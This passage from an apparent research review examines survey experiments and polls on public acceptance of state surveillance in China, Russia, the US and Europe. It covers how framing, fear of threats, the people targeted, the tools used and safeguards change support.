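In the Chinese student experiment, protective wording did not raise support, and disclosing a control purpose lowered it by almost a point. The bench example in Russia and the other four countries did not raise approval significantly either. This pattern does not hold everywhere, since mentioning terrorism raised support by 9 points in Pew's American experiment.

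One possibility is a pretreatment effect, because people in China may already have absorbed the protective message, which is common there. In *Protecting society from itself*, Steinhardt and Göbel (2026) hand-coded more than 1,500 posts sampled from almost 72,500 about social credit on the Chinese platform Weibo between 2014 and 2021. The main justification they found was that the system would restore norms society had lost. Few posts discussed privacy or state control. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found that the strongest supporters, who included wealthier and better-educated people, already saw the system as a source of benefits and honest dealing.

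If this is right, the students' average score of 7.5 may already include most of the effect. Consistent with this, Xu, Kostka and Cao found in a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users that people who knew about social credit through state media supported it more. However, people who rely on state media may differ in other ways that explain their support, and the survey cannot rule this out. A high score also leaves less room to rise than to fall, which would produce some asymmetry even without earlier exposure.

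A new issue makes a better test because people have heard little from either side. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) studied one in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*. In September 2023, the Chinese government asked for public comments on a proposed law against "harming national sentiments", which would have let police detain people for vaguely defined offences such as wearing offensive clothing. During the comment period, about 2,100 people either watched one-minute social media clips for or against the law or watched nothing. They could then comment on the law, and the researchers promised to pass their comments to the government anonymously.

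Among people who watched no clips, 11.4% wrote a comment opposing the law. Critical clips raised this share by 6.6 points and nationalist clips lowered it by 4.8. Nationalist clips also raised the share who wrote in support by 4 points, from 5.6%. Both kinds of clip had an effect, and the difference in size could easily be chance. The law concerned public order rather than monitoring, and defending national feelings is a vaguer promise than catching criminals. Still, the result fits the idea that protective messages about social credit have little effect because people have already heard them.

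Another explanation is the well-known tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. The Fisman experiment offers little support for it, because reassurance had nearly as large an effect as criticism. The student experiment can't test it, because the two texts were not of equal weight. One described the punishment of drunk drivers, a benefit students already had, since Chinese police do this without any social credit system. The other described the punishment of a critic, a harm that many may not have known about. A fair comparison would need a benefit people would not otherwise get and a harm of similar size, and neither this experiment nor the one by Chen and Zhan included such a pair.

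Research on emotions describes more specifically what people lose. Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* surveyed 4,507 people in China in the summer of 2023. Participants read about a fictional character, Xiao Zhang, who encountered surveillance, censorship or both in eight of the nine groups. In some versions Xiao Zhang learned that cameras capture everyone in public places, and in others that the authorities were recording his or her own payments, travel and chats. Participants rated how they would feel in that situation and what they would think of it.

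Happiness and other positive feelings fell in all eight groups. Negative feelings such as anger and fear rose significantly in only three, all of which had read about surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang personally. Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of positive feelings accounts for 40% to 80% of the effect on attitudes, and the rise in negative feelings for 3% to 10%. This may help explain the asymmetry. If monitoring makes people feel secure, another assurance that it keeps them safe adds little, but learning that it might target them can take that feeling away.

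These percentages are uncertain for two reasons. The study randomly assigned which story people read, but not how they felt about it, so the estimates assume that nothing else affected both their feelings and their attitudes. The questions also overlapped. Participants said how happy they would be in Xiao Zhang's place and, soon afterwards, how satisfied they would be, so similar answers may reflect a single judgement.

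Guo and Kostka also asked for opinions of the government's actual digital policies. Reading about personal surveillance lowered these opinions less than half as much as it lowered opinions of the fictional situation, and most of the separate versions had no significant effect. They suggest that people may have hidden their views or found ways to justify practices they live with. A simpler possibility is that readers disliked what happened to Xiao Zhang without changing their minds about the state, because a story about an invented person is poor evidence about real policies.

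The third explanation is that the disclosures told people facts they didn't know, while the protective texts only reworded what they already knew. If so, disclosure should have the largest effect on people who knew least. The student experiment supports this, because the repression text lowered support more among students who got their information only from state media. In Russia, however, Karpa and Rochlitz found that the examples had about the same effect on people who relied mainly on state-controlled media as on others, though people who relied on those media were more favourable throughout. And in Guo and Kostka's data, the strongest reactions came from well-educated people in their late twenties to mid-thirties who often read foreign news and should have been among the least surprised.

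This evidence is mixed partly because people's media use is a poor measure of what they know. A person who reads foreign news may know more about surveillance and also mind it more, which would have opposite effects on the result. Chen and Zhan's comparison has a similar weakness, because repression is both less familiar and more frightening than mass monitoring. An experimenter could do better by asking people beforehand how they believe the government uses its cameras, then disclosing one of those uses at random.

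The most likely explanation, which combines the first and third, is that a description changes support to the extent that it changes what people believe about the system. This fits the weak effect of protective wording in China, the larger effect of disclosure there, and the stronger effect of both kinds of message on an unfamiliar law. It is also consistent with Pew's 9-point difference, if some Americans had been unsure that the purpose was to fight terrorism. It fits less well with Guo and Kostka's results for well-informed readers, which suggest that some people react to being reminded of what they already know.

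### How long either effect lasts

Outside surveys, people often hear both sides of an issue repeatedly. Dennis Chong and James Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* tested competing messages about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. It found that a frame's effect depends more on its quality than on how often people hear it, and that competition alters framing effects without removing them. The Russian result fits this pattern, since approval among people given both examples fell between the figures for the vandal and the protester. In Chen and Zhan's experiment, everyone read the protective case, and disclosure still lowered support. A police force that answers reports of misuse by repeating that its cameras catch criminals can therefore expect to recover some support, but probably not all of it.

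Framing has less effect once opinions on an issue have hardened. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters fell back on their existing party loyalties whichever side the frame favored. Disclosing a control purpose therefore probably affects support most while a system is still little known.

The experiments on monitoring all measured opinions within minutes. Chen and Zhan acknowledge that early resistance could grow or turn into resignation, and that their data cannot show which. Guo and Kostka report that such feelings seemed to weaken over time, and one person they interviewed described being furious at first when censors removed posts. SCCEI's summary of the student experiment suggests that support may not recover easily once people know about repression. This goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers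 did not question the students again. In Russia, by contrast, mentioning petty crime recovered more than half of the lost support.

Only Fisman and colleagues followed up with their participants. Six months later, 82% remembered little or nothing of the videos, and the researchers no longer detected an effect on people's willingness to comment. But the follow-ups at six and twelve months drew only 333 responses, 16% of the original sample. Even if all 333 had been split between two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 7 points, as large as the biggest effect in the original experiment. The follow-up question was also hypothetical, because the comment period had ended. The data therefore do not rule out a lasting effect, though the forgetting makes one less likely.

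If people forget these messages, whoever can repeat theirs would have an advantage. A Chinese newspaper can present social credit as a cure for dishonesty every week, while a reader may come across one report of a punished protester and forget it by the next year. Even if one disclosure affects opinion more than one reassurance in a ten-minute survey, years of reassurance could have a greater effect. To test this, researchers would have to give people both kinds of message repeatedly over several months and survey the same people throughout.

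## How fear of harm changes what people accept

People who hear the same description of a monitoring system differ in how much danger they feel, and their sense of danger changes with events. A parent who opposed street cameras in May might accept them in June after a child goes missing nearby, even though the police describe the cameras the same way both times.

### A threshold for each liberty

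Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, model this as a comparison between two numbers. One is *R*, the risk a person perceives. The other is *c*, the level of risk above which that person would give up a particular liberty, such as privacy or a free press. The person gives up the liberty when

*R* > *c*

Suppose five people rate the danger of an epidemic from 0 to 10, and a bad week of news raises each rating by 2. Would they let the government track their phones?

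| Person | *R* before | *R* after | *c* for phone tracking | Accepts before | Accepts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 7 | no | no |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 | no | yes |
| Carla | 5 | 7 | 6 | no | yes |
| Dina | 6 | 8 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Emil | 3 | 5 | 8 | no | no |

Acceptance of tracking rises from 20% to 60%, but only because Ben and Carla started just below their thresholds. Dina had already accepted tracking, and Ana and Emil would need much worse news to accept it. Now suppose each person's threshold for government control of the press is 2 points higher than their threshold for tracking. Then only Dina accepts press control, both before and after the news, so the same rise in fear doesn't change support for it.

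Acceptance could also rise during a crisis because *c* falls, meaning that people start to care less about the liberty itself. Alsan and colleagues do not try to separate the two explanations.

### Estimating the effect of fear in the pandemic

Alsan and colleagues gathered about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Most came from a weekly survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries, and the rest from a longer survey of 13,352 people in seven countries in the spring of 2020. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during a crisis like the COVID-19 pandemic, for the sake of "the health and well-being of the whole society", and a rating of 6 or more counted as willing. In the first weeks, about 61% of Americans and more than 80% of Chinese respondents were willing. Since the question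 gave everyone this protective reason, the surveys measure what fear adds to willingness when a protective frame is already present.

In the weekly survey, people whose worry about health was one standard deviation higher were about 8 points more likely to be willing. But worried people differ from others in many ways, some of which could explain their answers, so Alsan and colleagues used instrumental-variable estimation. An instrument is something that affects people's answers only by changing how worried they are. Researchers divide the instrument's effect on willingness by its effect on worry to estimate how much worry itself changes willingness.

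One instrument was a text that the researchers showed to a random half of respondents outside China in the longer survey. It explained how fast the virus could spread and how it could overwhelm hospitals. Readers were 0.128 standard deviations more worried than non-readers. The published estimate is that a full standard deviation of extra worry raises willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 points, which implies that the readers were only about 2 points more willing than the non-readers:

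2 points ÷ 0.128 ≈ 16 points

The 16-point estimate is thus a projection to a much larger rise in fear than the text produced. It assumes that each further increase in worry has the same effect as the first. Under the threshold model, the effect could vary because the number of people just below their thresholds can change as worry rises. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 31 points.

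The other instrument was the number of recent Covid deaths in the respondent's region. When deaths rose in a region, so did worry and willingness to give up rights. Willingness rose by an estimated 10.5 points per standard deviation of worry, with an interval from about 6 to 15. The estimate was 12.9 points for letting the government access personal data and 22.9 for suspending democratic procedures.

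Each instrument could have influenced people other than through fear. Deaths lead governments to impose lockdowns, so Alsan and colleagues adjusted for how strict the rules were. The text is harder to defend, because it also explained how public health measures relieve hospitals. Readers may have become more willing to accept restrictions because they now thought restrictions worked, not because they were more afraid.

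Answers to another question make this less likely. Respondents said how many lives a tracking policy would have to save, out of every 100 that Covid would otherwise take, before they would support it. Their opinion of how well tracking works should not affect this answer, since the question is about how well it would have to work. In the control group, the average for tracking everybody's phones was 55 lives, and an increase in worry of one standard deviation lowered it by an estimated 14. However, similar questions about stay-at-home rules and border closures showed no clear effect, and the threshold model does not explain why fear would make people more willing to accept tracking but not the other measures.

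The survey also came close to measuring behaviour by asking whether respondents wanted a link to a contact-tracing app, which records whose phones have been near each other so it can warn people who were close to someone infected. About 47% of the control group wanted one, and an extra standard deviation of worry raised the share by an estimated 22.2 percentage points. The actual gap between readers and non-readers was again much smaller, about 3 points. Asking for a link is also a smaller step than keeping the app on a phone for months.

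Fear seems to make people more willing to give up rights only when the measure addresses what they fear. Respondents who worried about their household's finances were, if anything, slightly less willing to do so. Willingness also fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and mid-June 2020, as worry about health eased. Laws and databases created at the peak of worry do not shrink in the same way, so Alsan and colleagues call for safeguards that end such restrictions when the crisis ends.

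### People who are afraid and still refuse

Poorer people and Black Americans were less willing to trade rights for protection, even though the virus hit them especially hard. In the longer survey, people in the poorest quarter by income were 14 points less willing to give up rights than those in the richest quarter. People without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. These gaps remained when Alsan and colleagues compared people who were equally worried, so in the model's terms the disadvantaged groups have higher thresholds.

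Alsan and colleagues connect the result for Black Americans to a long struggle for civil rights and to having few other routes to political power. Experience of a repressive state seems to have a similar effect. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans to give up civil liberties. A national average hides these differences, which matter when a government treats majority support as everyone's consent.

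In Poland, values predicted acceptance better than fear did. Wnuk, Oleksy and Maison (2020), in *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies*, surveyed 1,046 Poles in mid-March 2020, days after the first restrictions. People who feared infection were only slightly more favourable to letting the authorities follow citizens' movements with sensors and apps. Those with both of two fears about infection scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with neither. Feeling that the outbreak had taken away control of one's life was a stronger predictor. In a second survey the following week, authoritarian attitudes and commitment to individual liberty both predicted acceptance better than fear of infection or the feeling of lost control. These are correlations, but they fit a model in which most of the variation between people lies in *c*.

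### Terrorism, trust and anxiety

Darren Davis and Brian Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, studied the same trade-off after the attacks of 11 September 2001 through a telephone survey of 1,488 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002. According to the university's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84% were concerned about another attack, yet 66% opposed government monitoring of phone calls and emails. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Davis and Silver reported that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties, and concluded that a large threat can make people substantially more willing to give up rights.

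The press release and the article are compatible because the release reports how many people accepted monitoring, and the article reports how acceptance changes with fear. In the threshold model, fear can lead many people to accept monitoring while most remain below their thresholds.

Americans who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security at every level of threat. This makes sense if people consider the risk of misuse, because fear of terrorists doesn't give them a reason to expect officials to handle phone records honestly. African Americans were also much less willing than white Americans to make this trade, even after Davis and Silver took other factors into account.

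Trust can also fall quickly. Davis continued the surveys for three years. The Independent Institute, reviewing the resulting book, *Negative Liberty*, reports that the share of Americans who trusted the government passed 60% after the attacks and fell back to about 30% by late 2004. It concludes that people stay willing to give up liberties only while they both feel threatened and trust the government. If so, the months after an attack are an unusually favourable time for a government to introduce monitoring, but public support in those months is a poor guide to what people will accept later.

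"Fear" covers at least two reactions with different political effects. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) distinguished perceived threat, a judgement that more attacks are likely, from anxiety, a feeling of distress. They found that most Americans perceived a high threat without being very anxious, and that this majority supported the Bush administration's antiterrorism policies at home and abroad. The very anxious minority wanted the country to withdraw from world affairs and was less supportive of military action, because anxiety makes people avoid risk.

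Anxiety's effect on support for monitoring is less clear, since monitoring poses no such obvious danger to the person being monitored. The *R* in the threshold model corresponds to the judgement, but Alsan and colleagues' weekly survey asked people how worried they were, which probably captures some of both judgement and anxiety. This evidence suggests that an official who wants support for monitoring would do better to convince people that an attack is likely than to upset them.

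The type of attack may have little effect on support for surveillance. For *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues (2024) ran survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel that varied whether an attack was a cyberattack or a conventional one, and whether it killed anyone. Neither difference changed support. Support differed much more between countries. Israelis were generally more supportive of every kind of surveillance, the British strongly supported CCTV, and Americans were less supportive overall.

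The experiments compared one attack with another, so the result does not show that threat is irrelevant. The differences between countries could reflect long experience of terrorism in Israel, familiarity with street cameras in Britain or many other things. The result does suggest that a single story in a questionnaire, even one about deaths, rarely changes how much danger people feel.

Real attacks also affect people unevenly. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same people that happened to take place immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. How threatened people felt afterwards depended on how threatening they had already found cyberattacks, so an attack that raises *R* for one person can leave it unchanged for another.

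### Who seems to be the danger

In *Explaining Support for COVID-19 Cell Phone Contact Tracing*, Rheault and Musulan (2021) tested two kinds of alarming news on 1,200 Canadians in late May 2020. One group read a real news story about people in Toronto ignoring distancing rules. Another read that the health minister had said 30% to 70% of Canadians might catch the virus. A third group read nothing. Everyone then said whether they supported the government's participation in a contact-tracing app, choosing "yes", "yes, but only if using the app is voluntary" or "no". Overall, 38% chose the unconditional "yes".

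The story about rule-breakers raised that share by about 9 points, though with about 400 people per group, the true gain could be from 2 to 16 points. The infection forecast had no reliable effect on support, although it described a far greater danger to the reader. It made people more likely to write, in their own words, that the app should have limits.

A forecast from March may have been old news by the end of May, but Rheault and Musulan offer a more interesting explanation. They suggest that the story about rule-breakers makes other people the danger, so monitoring seems aimed at them, whereas the forecast makes the reader a likely carrier whom the app would track. In the threshold model, this means that *c* depends on whom a person expects the monitoring to catch. People who read about the rule-breakers were also more likely to justify the app by the risk that others posed. Research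 on terrorism is consistent with this explanation. *An anger based framework for understanding terrorism driven shift* (2025) reports three experiments, with 2,395 participants in total, in which anger changed people's politics more than other reactions did, though the changes were narrow. Anger requires someone to blame, and a forecast about a virus doesn't identify anyone.

### Why a protective frame may do little without a felt threat

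A protective purpose did not guarantee majority support for monitoring, even in a pandemic. Zhang, Kreps and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 Americans on 24 and 25 June 2020 for *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Only 42% supported the government encouraging everyone to use a contact-tracing app, compared with 62% for compulsory temperature checks at shop and workplace entrances. The virus was still spreading, though Alsan and colleagues' surveys suggest that worry had eased since March.

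Zhang and colleagues also tried to remind a random half of respondents of the danger by first asking about their own experience of Covid. This did not change support for an app, perhaps because people in June 2020 already had the danger in mind. People who knew someone with the virus, or whose health put them at particular risk, were more supportive of monitoring in general, so being reminded of a danger is apparently different from feeling exposed to it. Keeping the data on users' phones instead of a central server raised the stated likelihood of downloading the app by 5.4 points. None of the five other features that the researchers varied had a detectable effect.

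People who feel threatened are more likely to accept monitoring only if they also believe it would help. Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020), in *Assessing Dimensions of the Security-Liberty Trade-off in the United States*, analysed a 2007 telephone survey of 1,036 Americans about five measures, including email reading, wiretaps and the collection of phone records. Interviewers asked separately whether each measure would reduce terrorism and whether it violated privacy. On average, fewer than one in five respondents thought a measure did both. Most of the others thought either that it worked without violating their privacy or that it violated their privacy and didn't work. Perceived threat was associated with greater support only among the half of respondents who thought at least three of the five measures worked.

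Krueger and colleagues' result suggests a small addition to the threshold model. Let *e* be the share of the danger that a person believes the monitoring would remove. The person then accepts it when

*R* × *e* > *c*

A protective frame such as "to prevent terrorist attacks" is mainly a claim about *e*. Suppose it raises *e* from 0.3 to 0.5 for two people who both have a threshold of 3. For a frightened person with an *R* of 8, *eR* rises from 2.4 to 4, and she changes her mind. For someone with an *R* of 2, it rises from 0.6 to 1, and he still refuses. The TikTok experiment fits this pattern, since seeing the app as a threat was associated with support for a ban only among people who had read the security version.

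The evidence for this version of the model is still limited. Krueger and colleagues' data come from a single survey, and some people's existing support for a policy may lead them to say it works. Party loyalty also plays a part. Among the best-informed respondents, supporters of President Bush were 53 points more likely than his opponents to rate the measures as highly effective, compared with 23 points among the least informed. Opponents who followed the news had heard the protective case and did not believe it, so repeating it would probably not have helped.

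A frame could also frighten people, because "to find missing children" reminds readers that children go missing. But Alsan and colleagues' text, which ran to several screens, raised worry by only 0.128 standard deviations. Their estimates for giving up privacy were 12.9 and 20.3 points per standard deviation of worry, which imply that a short phrase that raised worry as much as their text did would increase acceptance by 2 or 3 points. Pew's anti-terrorism phrase added 9 points in July 2013, three months after the Boston Marathon bombing, so most of that gain probably came from giving people who already worried about terrorism a reason for the data collection. A phrase about a less familiar danger might raise worry by more than 0.128, since most people in the spring of 2020 were already thinking about the virus, but it would have to persuade people both that the danger was real and that monitoring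 would reduce it.

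## How targets, tools and safeguards change acceptance

The experiments on purpose, disclosure and fear mostly changed what people knew or felt about a monitoring system, not the system itself. A government can also change whom it watches, which tools it uses, how long it keeps the data and who checks its work. Several European experiments have varied these features, often in the same text as a protective reason, so their effects can be compared.

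### Everyone or only suspects

Blanket monitoring, also called dragnet or mass surveillance, collects data on a whole population, while targeted monitoring collects it only on particular suspects. Ziller and Helbling (2021), in *Public support for state surveillance*, compared support for the two in Germany in August 2019 and in France, Spain and the United Kingdom that December. All respondents read that politicians from the governing parties wanted stricter surveillance laws. The laws would create an information system combining communications and video data, including data from facial recognition and motion detection.

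Random additions produced 18 versions of this text. Some people read that the measures would affect all citizens, others that they would affect only potential criminals, and others read nothing about scope. The text could also say that independent IT specialists were still discussing how secure the data would be, or that they had found it "by no means secure". Some versions also gave the number of recent terrorist attacks in the country and the number of people killed.

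Limiting the measures to potential criminals raised support by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the country. Saying the measures would affect everyone made no detectable difference. Most people who read about a database of faces and phone calls had probably assumed it would include them, so only the narrow target was new information.

Mentioning the attacks raised support by 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations, at least as much as narrowing the target did. It did not noticeably change how much people preferred targeted to blanket monitoring, so the two gains seem to add together.

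A facial recognition system cannot literally affect only potential criminals, because it has to scan every passing face to find the few it is looking for. Respondents may have taken the sentence to mean that the police would keep or use only suspects' data. The experiment therefore measures the effect of promising a narrow target, but not how much of the gain would remain once people learned how the cameras work.

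*Security vs. civil liberties* (2023) found a similar preference in another German experiment, from June 2022. The 2,045 participants imagined a terrorist attack, read that politicians wanted to monitor phone calls, letters, emails, social media accounts and chats, and rated their support from 1 to 10. Compared with a version that didn't mention scope, support was 0.57 points lower when the measures covered every citizen and 0.66 points higher when they covered only suspects. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the 1.23-point gap between blanket and targeted monitoring is roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

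Mentioning blanket monitoring lowered support in this study, unlike in Ziller and Helbling's experiment. People may picture phone tapping as something the police do to suspects, and a camera database as something that records everyone, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

Some respondents in the 2022 experiment also read that the attack put "citizens like you, your family and friends" in serious danger. This did not raise support overall, but it also did not make them feel more threatened, so it is a poor test of how fear affects support. Respondents who read that they were in danger clearly preferred targeted to blanket monitoring, while those who read that they were not in danger showed no significant preference. The paper suggests that people in danger may not want the extra burden of being watched, but does not test this.

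### The party behind the proposal

The same experiment varied which politicians proposed the monitoring. Compared with naming no party, naming the Greens lowered support by 0.49 points and naming the far-right AfD lowered it by 0.91 points. Naming the AfD reduced support more than extending the monitoring to every citizen did, although this difference could be due to chance.

About 72% of respondents disliked the AfD and 41% disliked the Greens. When the AfD made the proposal, people who disliked the party rated the proposal about 2 points lower than everyone else did. When the Greens made it, the gap was 1.3 points. Supporters of either party were no more favourable than people who were neutral about it, so naming a party mostly lowered acceptance among people who disliked it.

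Antoine and Pew both found that security wording works about equally well on a government's supporters and its opponents. But people who oppose a party respond badly to its name. A police chief whom most residents trust could therefore win more support than an unpopular mayor for the same cameras, described in the same words.

### Whether the monitoring works

In spring 2016, months after the Paris attacks, Trüdinger and Ziller (2022, *Considered effective?*) asked 774 Germans about surveillance to stop a planned terrorist attack. Each person read three short scenarios that varied six features: the terrorists' ideology, method and targets, the attack's timing and likely casualties, and whether the measures were "relatively certain" or "relatively uncertain" to prevent it.

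After each scenario, respondents rated three kinds of phone and internet monitoring from 0 to 10. Average support was 8.59 for monitoring suspects with a warrant, 5.15 for monitoring suspects without one, and 2.0 for monitoring as many citizens as possible without one. Dropping the warrant lowered support by 3.4 points, and extending the monitoring from suspects to the public lowered it by about 3 more. As with Chen and Zhan's ratings, rating the measures side by side may have widened these gaps, but they are still far larger than any effect a phrase about purpose has had.

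Effectiveness mattered more than any other feature of the scenarios. Trüdinger and Ziller report an effect of 0.31 to 0.64 standard deviations, but these figures seem inconsistent with their regression table, which uses points on the 0-to-10 scale. In that table, the gain for suspects without a warrant is at most 0.96 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. The published figures are probably scale points, which would make the effect between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Effectiveness has the largest effect of the six features in either unit.

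The result bears on the threshold condition *R* × *e* > *c* because the researchers randomly varied *e*, the share of the danger that monitoring would remove. If fear and effectiveness multiply, the promise of success should matter more to people who are more afraid of terrorism. Trüdinger and Ziller found no significant sign of this, so the experiment does not support the multiplication. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out, and every respondent had just read about a planned attack, which may have narrowed the differences in *R*.

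Telling people that blanket monitoring works had less effect on their acceptance the more they feared for their own liberty. It had no effect on the most fearful, whose objection it did not address. This supports the idea that people far from their thresholds don't change their minds.

In a British survey on police facial recognition by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, 61% of respondents ranked effectiveness above transparency and accepted that the public might not always know when the police were using it.

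### Six features of an intelligence operation

*Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In February 2024, 1,423 Dutch people each rated six scenarios of data collection by the AIVD, the Dutch domestic intelligence service, on a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). The average rating was 5.19, with a standard deviation of 1.54.

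The table shows how much each feature lowered the rating compared with the most acceptable version of that feature.

| Feature | Most acceptable version | Change in rating for other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Terrorist attack | Attack on the power grid −0.44; theft of trade secrets −0.72; disinformation −0.77 |
| People watched | A few residents of a non-EU country | A few Dutch residents −0.08; thousands of non-EU residents −0.28; thousands of Dutch residents −0.44 |
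| Storage | Irrelevant data destroyed | Everything kept −0.33 |
| Method | Data from a foreign service | Request to another organisation −0.10; wiretap −0.12; hacking −0.16 |
| Duration | Once | Three months −0.07; systematic −0.08 |
| Type of data | Air passenger data | No significant difference |

The threat had the largest effect on acceptance, which fits the view that protective framing matters. Each design feature had a smaller effect, but if the effects add up, together they can outweigh the threat. For example, the AIVD might fight disinformation by obtaining a few foreigners' passenger data once from another country's service and destroying whatever is irrelevant. The average rating would then be about 5.4. If it instead fought terrorism, the stronger reason, by systematically hacking the devices of thousands of Dutch residents for their internet traffic and keeping everything, the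 rating would be about 5.1.

The tool mattered much less in this experiment than in China, where Chen and Zhan found analysis of phone use far less popular than street cameras. Hacking a device lowered acceptance by only 0.16 points compared with receiving data from a foreign service, about a tenth of a standard deviation. One reason may be that the Dutch scenarios always described an investigation of a specific threat, while Chinese respondents rated monitoring that could apply to anyone, including themselves.

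Even the least acceptable combination would score about 4.3, slightly above neutral. Oomens and colleagues suggest that people accept concrete operations more readily than surveillance in the abstract, and advise intelligence services to explain the trade-offs behind their decisions. Their suggestion may be right, but every respondent received details of concrete operations, so the experiment cannot show that those details raised support. Other factors may also have raised the scores: respondents had first read that the law regulates the AIVD and that oversight bodies supervise it, the Dutch are fairly trusting of their institutions, and older people, who were more favourable, were overrepresented in the sample.

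### Privacy as fitting the setting

Oomens and colleagues drew on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2010 book, to choose their features. According to the theory, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting where it happens. For example, a patient expects her doctor to discuss her test results with a specialist, but the doctor would violate her privacy by sending the same results to her employer.

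The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters:

- the type of information
- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information passes on, such as consent, a legal duty or secrecy

An acceptable flow of information can become unacceptable when its recipient or conditions change. A driver may not mind neighbours seeing the car leave every morning. A network of cameras that records the car at every junction and lets a distant agency search the records changes both the recipient and the conditions, even though each sighting happens on a public road.

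This predicts that no type of data is sensitive or harmless in itself, and the Dutch results are consistent with that. The type of data had no significant effect of its own, but it changed which methods people preferred. An informant was the most acceptable source for data on people's contacts and communications but the least acceptable for internet traffic.

Opinion about phone tracking also varies with the setting. In an American study that Biały and colleagues review, almost 70% supported tracking a phone's location when its owner seemed likely to commit a crime. Support was below 50% in other cases, and more people opposed than supported tracking at protests, public events and polling places. The police receive the same kind of data each time, but people don't expect them to record who attends a protest.

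Acceptance of licence plate readers varies even more widely with their use. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, released in September 2026, reports a survey of 1,435 US adults. Of these, 88.3% accepted using the cameras to find missing or abducted children, and 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. Who receives the data also matters. According to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*, very liberal and conservative respondents differed by 71.6 percentage points in their concern that the data could reach US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a wider gap than on any other question. Contextual integrity relies on the norms of a setting, but Americans evidently disagree about what those norms are.

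The theory has two weaknesses in explaining these results. First, purpose had the largest effect in the Dutch experiment but is not one of the theory's five parameters. Nissenbaum allows that purpose can shape the norms, and Oomens and colleagues argue that it should be central. Second, the theory does not specify in advance how much each parameter matters. If respondents had fully accepted hacking, a researcher could have concluded that people expect spies to hack. In a stricter test, researchers would ask one group what they expect the police or intelligence services to do, and use the answers to predict which scenarios a different group will accept.

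### Which safeguards raise support

There is less randomised evidence on safeguards than on targets. In Pew's experiment, court approval raised acceptance by 12 points. In the four countries Ziller and Helbling studied, reading that specialists had found the data insecure lowered support by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations, about as much as a narrow target raised it. Reading about a continuing debate over security lowered it only slightly. In the Dutch experiment, keeping all the data lowered support by about 0.2 standard deviations.

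By contrast, trust in oversight did not significantly predict acceptance among the Dutch respondents once the analysis accounted for trust in institutions and in the AIVD's competence. All the respondents had read that the AIVD was supervised, so the study compared people who trusted that supervision more with people who trusted it less. It did not test whether supervision itself affects acceptance.

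Direct poll questions about safeguards produce higher percentages, but these are harder to interpret. RAND's *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence* lists possible requirements for government use of facial recognition. Among Americans, 82% called a court order for certain uses important, 79% said the same about destroying images when they were no longer needed, and 72% about regular audits. Nearly 89% called special training important. Respondents did not have to give anything up to call a safeguard important, so people who would accept the technology with or without audits could still say that audits matter.

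The National Policing Institute asked people to choose the safeguards that would most raise their confidence in licence plate readers. Independent external audits were the most common choice, at 41.8%. If their police department adopted the measures they had picked, 57.5% said their support would increase and 2.9% said it would fall. In the same survey, accurate but one-sided messages moved policy preferences by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. The institute concludes that governance, not messaging, changes these views.

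That conclusion goes too far, because the two figures measure different things. The effect of the messages is how much reading them shifted people's preferences. The 57.5% is the share who predicted that they would become more supportive, by an unknown amount, if their own conditions were met. Some of them were already supporters, and some opponents might move only from strong to mild opposition. To compare the two fairly, the institute would have had to tell a random group that an outside auditor already checks every search and then ask for their views. The messages may also have had a larger effect than the survey detected. If about a third of respondents read each message and a third read neither, the margin of error on each shift was about 6 points, so the survey barely rules out a gain of 9 points like Pew's.

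The ranking of safeguards also varies between polls. *Public aid or public worry?* presents a poll on plate readers commissioned by Hanwha Vision, which sells surveillance cameras. Of the respondents, 28.7% said public reports on how the data was used would do most to restore trust, and only 16.4% chose independent audits, the lowest share among the four options the company reports. The ranking may differ because the poll offered different answers or used a different sample.

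The polls agree more closely on deletion. Police1 reports that 53% of the institute's respondents wanted police to keep plate data unconnected to a crime for no more than 30 days, and another 21% said police should not collect it at all. *Three-Quarters of Americans Want 'On/Off' Switch for AI Surveillance* (Security Sales & Integration, 2026) reports a Harris Poll, commissioned by the security company LiveView Technologies, in which 67% wanted non-suspicious plate data deleted within 30 days. LiveView profits from cameras, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate support for deletion.

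Albert's planned German experiment on smartphones would be a better test because its scenarios combine the court order with different numbers of people affected and different types of data. Its results do not appear to be public yet.

### Claims and limits on one scale

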